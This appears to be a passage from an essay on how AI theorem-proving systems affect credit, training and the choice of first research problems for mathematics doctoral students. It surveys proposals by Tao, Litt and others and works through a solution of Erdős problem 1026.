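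Tao quotes several of the recommendations to individual mathematicians, which are to disclose the tools they use, make papers easier to review, reserve credit and responsibility for people, and search actively for the sources of ideas that an AI system fails to attribute. These mainly address lost credit, and none of them would have kept a problem open for a student. If OpenAI's October papers had followed the advice on attribution, Huiberts would have had less to complain about. Careful attribution also helps ideas spread, because it leads readers back to the original work.

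Tao suggests a rule of thumb that might indirectly reserve some problems for people. He thinks authors should not publish a result, even one with a computer-checked proof, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it that is correct and properly attributed. Under this rule, someone who prompts a model for a proof they cannot follow could not claim the result, so a student would still have time to publish a version they understood. The rule would not stop an expert who used a model, because they could read the proof in an afternoon and then explain it.

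The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Timothy Gowers questions categorical rules that only people can receive credit, but also warns that expertise and mathematical culture could erode. Whether a paper lists the model as an author makes little difference to a student who has lost their thesis problem. It matters more to students whether the person who typed the prompt gets the same recognition as someone who worked out the proof.

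The second declaration came on 11 September, in the week of the Navier–Stokes dispute. Tao (2026) published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It was signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, including Stadlmann's former supervisor, James Maynard. The signatories write that companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark is damaging mathematics, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". Tao regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had done.

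This declaration is closer to the argument about apprenticeship than Leiden's recommendations are. It describes students and ideas as the profession's most precious resources, and says that supervisors often suggest problems mainly to develop a student's skills. The signatories also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to cite earlier work, so the declaration covers all three losses. But they propose no specific remedy. They ask mathematicians, companies and society to address the issues urgently, and do not ask any company to leave a problem alone. The declaration can put pressure on companies, but nobody could use it to check whether a company had complied.

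On 30 September, theHigherGeometer quoted a more specific demand, from a set of recommendations calling on AI companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" that other scientists cannot use. The post does not name the issuing body. If the companies complied, they would lose their head start, which would help an established researcher in Buckmaster's position. A doctoral student would gain less, because any user could try the problem as soon as the model went on sale.

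### Erdős problem 1026

Tao's example of AI used well is work on a problem that Erdős posed in 1975. Given a sequence of n different positive numbers, such as 4, 1, 3, 2, the task is to choose some of them, keeping their order, so that the chosen numbers only rise or only fall and their sum is as large as possible. Here the best choice is 4, 3, 2, with a sum of 9 out of a total of 10. Erdős's wording was vague, and users of the Erdős problems website settled on a precise version. They defined c(n) as the largest fraction of the total that one can always obtain, whatever the numbers are, and set out to calculate it.

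In December 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, which produced a Lean proof that c(n) = 1/k when n = k². Koishi Chan then found another proof by adapting a classical argument of Erdős and George Szekeres. Tao used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for good constructions, to explore other values of n, and the results suggested a general formula. Lawrence Wu noticed a connection with a different Erdős problem, about packing squares into a larger square. A recent paper by Jineon Baek, Junnosuke Koizumi and Takahiro Ueoro contained the packing theorem they needed. Tao described the work on his blog the same month.

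The connection with squares has a short explanation. Let S be the largest sum obtainable. For each number xᵢ, let uᵢ be the largest sum of a rising selection that ends at xᵢ, and vᵢ the largest sum of a falling one. Each xᵢ then defines a square of side xᵢ with its top right corner at (uᵢ, vᵢ). If a later number xⱼ is larger than xᵢ, it can extend the rising selection, so uⱼ is at least uᵢ + xⱼ and xⱼ's square lies entirely to the right of xᵢ's. If xⱼ is smaller, its square lies entirely above xᵢ's. The squares therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a square of side S.

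Comparing areas gives Σxᵢ² ≤ S². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σxᵢ)² ≤ nΣxᵢ², so

S ≥ (Σxᵢ)/√n.

When n = k², one can arrange k² nearly equal numbers so that no rising or falling selection has more than k of them, which shows that 1/k is the best possible fraction. For other values of n, the packing theorem gives the sharper result

c(k² + 2a + 1) = k/(k² + a), for whole numbers a from −k to k (leaving out k = 1, a = −1).

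With k = 2 and a = −1, for example, c(3) = 2/3.

Mathematicians got an answer from the work and also learned that two of Erdős's questions, one about sequences and one about geometry, are closely related. The proof is simple enough for an undergraduate course. The discussion was public, so readers could see whom to credit for each step.

It did less for training. The main steps took a few days, and no doctoral student spent a year discovering the link with squares. A beginner who joined in would have seen experts choosing what to try next, as David Roberts did when he followed Polymath8, but would have had to be quick to contribute. People had plenty left to do in 2025 because Aristotle had solved only part of the problem. A late-2026 model might settle all of it in one run, so anyone who wanted the same kind of collaboration would have to stop the model early.

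### Insights and Math 2.0

On 5 September, Tao called for companies to compete to announce new insights, which would address the problem of lost ideas. This could also help students if a company published an idea and left other people to work out its consequences. If OpenAI had announced only that small primes in one product can make up for a large prime in another, a doctoral student could have spent a year finding out how far the prime gap bound would fall. But anyone with a model could also have found the answer, probably in much less time.

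Tao did not say how anyone would judge the competition. A theorem is right or wrong and a bound is a number, but the value of an insight becomes clear when other people use it, which may take years. This makes insights harder to turn into a benchmark, which is why the proposal appeals to Tao. It also makes the competition less appealing to a company that wants a result to announce on launch day.

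Tao's larger programme, Math 2.0, starts from the idea that solving a problem is only one stage in a longer process. In his essay, he divides the process into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that textbooks teach. AI has sped up the first two most. He expects "proof indigestion", with results piling up at each later stage, unless mathematicians change their habits. He wants the profession to give less prestige to being first and more to explaining, refereeing and organising what it knows. In his Caltech slides, Tao says that further "blind optimization" of problem solving is now actively harmful.

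At Harvard on 16 November, he described a more adventurous part of the programme. FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reports that he compared existing mathematics to medicine based only on case studies. With AI, mathematicians could try one method on a thousand problems and measure how often it works, as in a drug trial. He joked that this had been impossible because "you need a thousand grad students for that."

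Supervisors would learn from such a trial which methods work on which kinds of problem, and so regain some of the feel for difficulty that they have lost to AI. But the trial would also solve many of the thousand problems, including some that graduate students might have learned on. Researchers could avoid some of this damage by publishing success rates but withholding the individual proofs for a few years, which would be another way of reserving problems.

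At the same event Tao advised students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose, and to use AI only for the second group. He gives AI most of his coding and literature searches and does the mathematics himself. This advice directly addresses the loss of skill, and any student can follow it without waiting for a company or a department to act. It is easier for Tao to follow, though, because he knows from decades of research which skills he needs. Wouter Castryck entered Polymath8 through programming and learned number theory from there, and Stadlmann's skill in computation was central to her result. A student who gave up coding in the first year might lose a way into research without knowing it.

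### Changing the doctorate

Litt doubts that any plan should depend on the companies. He says the basic issue is the technology, not the behaviour of the people who sell it, so mathematics needs arrangements that would still work if every company behaved badly. A reserve would not meet that standard unless it could still work after some breaches. He gives the profession two goals, to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians. Universities have mostly measured progress towards both by counting theorems, and he thinks they should now protect the goals rather than the theorem count.

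Litt also warns against rewarding people for what AI currently does badly, such as exposition or asking good questions, because models improve faster than universities change. This is a serious problem for the parts of Math 2.0 that give people credit for explaining proofs. Tao told the Harvard audience that AI still cannot write a good textbook, but a student who began a doctorate on that basis would not finish until about 2031.

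Litt wants to preserve practices such as learning seminars, chance conversations that spark an idea, and students dropping in on professors to talk about mathematics. These address loss of skill, and a better model would not make them pointless, because their purpose is to change the people who take part. They do not replace the experience of working alone on something uncertain, which a department would still have to provide.

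Etingof and Gerovitch apply similar thinking to graduate education. Besides their proposed changes to examinations and theses, they want students to learn through mentoring, discussion and collaborative work, and they think students who prefer not to use AI should be free to avoid it. They also outline an AI-assisted research lab where people think together and carefully use and check what AI produces. They write that "there is no button to opt out", and they doubt that mathematicians can stop AI or even slow it down much.

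A lab of this kind would address the loss of ideas, because a group that checks AI's output together has to understand it. Whether it also trained beginners would depend on how the group divided the work. The tailors Lave and Wenger described learned because the shop needed someone to sew on buttons. In a mathematics lab, the equivalent tasks would be checking a lemma, working out an example or writing a short program, and a senior member could have a model do each in minutes. The surgeons Beane studied stopped involving trainees for much the same reason. A lab would therefore have to reserve a few tasks for newcomers and accept slower progress.

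Students also have to want the training. The day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, a student came to Gireeja Ranade's office hours at the University of California, Berkeley, and asked, half seriously, for therapy. *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) quotes another student, who used to be motivated, as saying, "I don't feel like putting in any effort at all". Ranade asks how to ensure that demanding jobs will exist for the next generation and that enough students will be willing to train for them.

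A supply of trained mathematicians is partly a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. A department that trains someone for an extra year bears the cost, while another university or a company may get most of the benefit. A person who leaves a tempting problem for a stranger's student is in a similar position. Neither has much reason to act alone, so reserving problems and lengthening training both need agreements between institutions or outside money.

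Mathematicians have at least begun to discuss such rules for themselves. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that Tao told them at the Congress not to let "external actors" decide which uses of AI are acceptable. On 4 December, Braverman (2026) argued in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematicians should ask what they want to happen to mathematics, because the usual question of what will happen to it treats them as spectators. The same blog page has a survey on how FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, should change now that machines prove theorems better than people.

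### What the companies have done

OpenAI changed several of its practices in the autumn. Aaronson writes that it released its 372 results in October on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Etingof and Gerovitch describe the group as independent. In September Tao had complained that companies refused to disclose their negative results. OpenAI reported how many problems its model had failed on with the October release. It also promised clearer papers, better citations and money for workshops.

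Even people who wish a company had never produced its results can sensibly advise it to publish them, because a student is better off learning at once that a problem has been solved than spending two years on one that a company has secretly solved. But publishing also removed hundreds of open problems in one day. To keep a problem for students, a company has to decide not to run its model on it, and OpenAI had run its model on about 4,000 problems.

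The promised improvement in writing was badly needed. One of the October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told her husband, Aaronson, that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked GPT-6 Astra for a usable statement of what one central component achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Even so, she could imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out.

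Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, ten weeks after 25 Fields medallists objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Alpöge guided the work, which made it closer than a single prompt would be to the collaboration Tao recommends. No supervisor would have given the Riemann hypothesis to a beginner, so the proof didn't take away anyone's first problem. OpenAI's October method is a much greater threat to first problems, because it is cheap enough to use on questions that only a student would have cared about.
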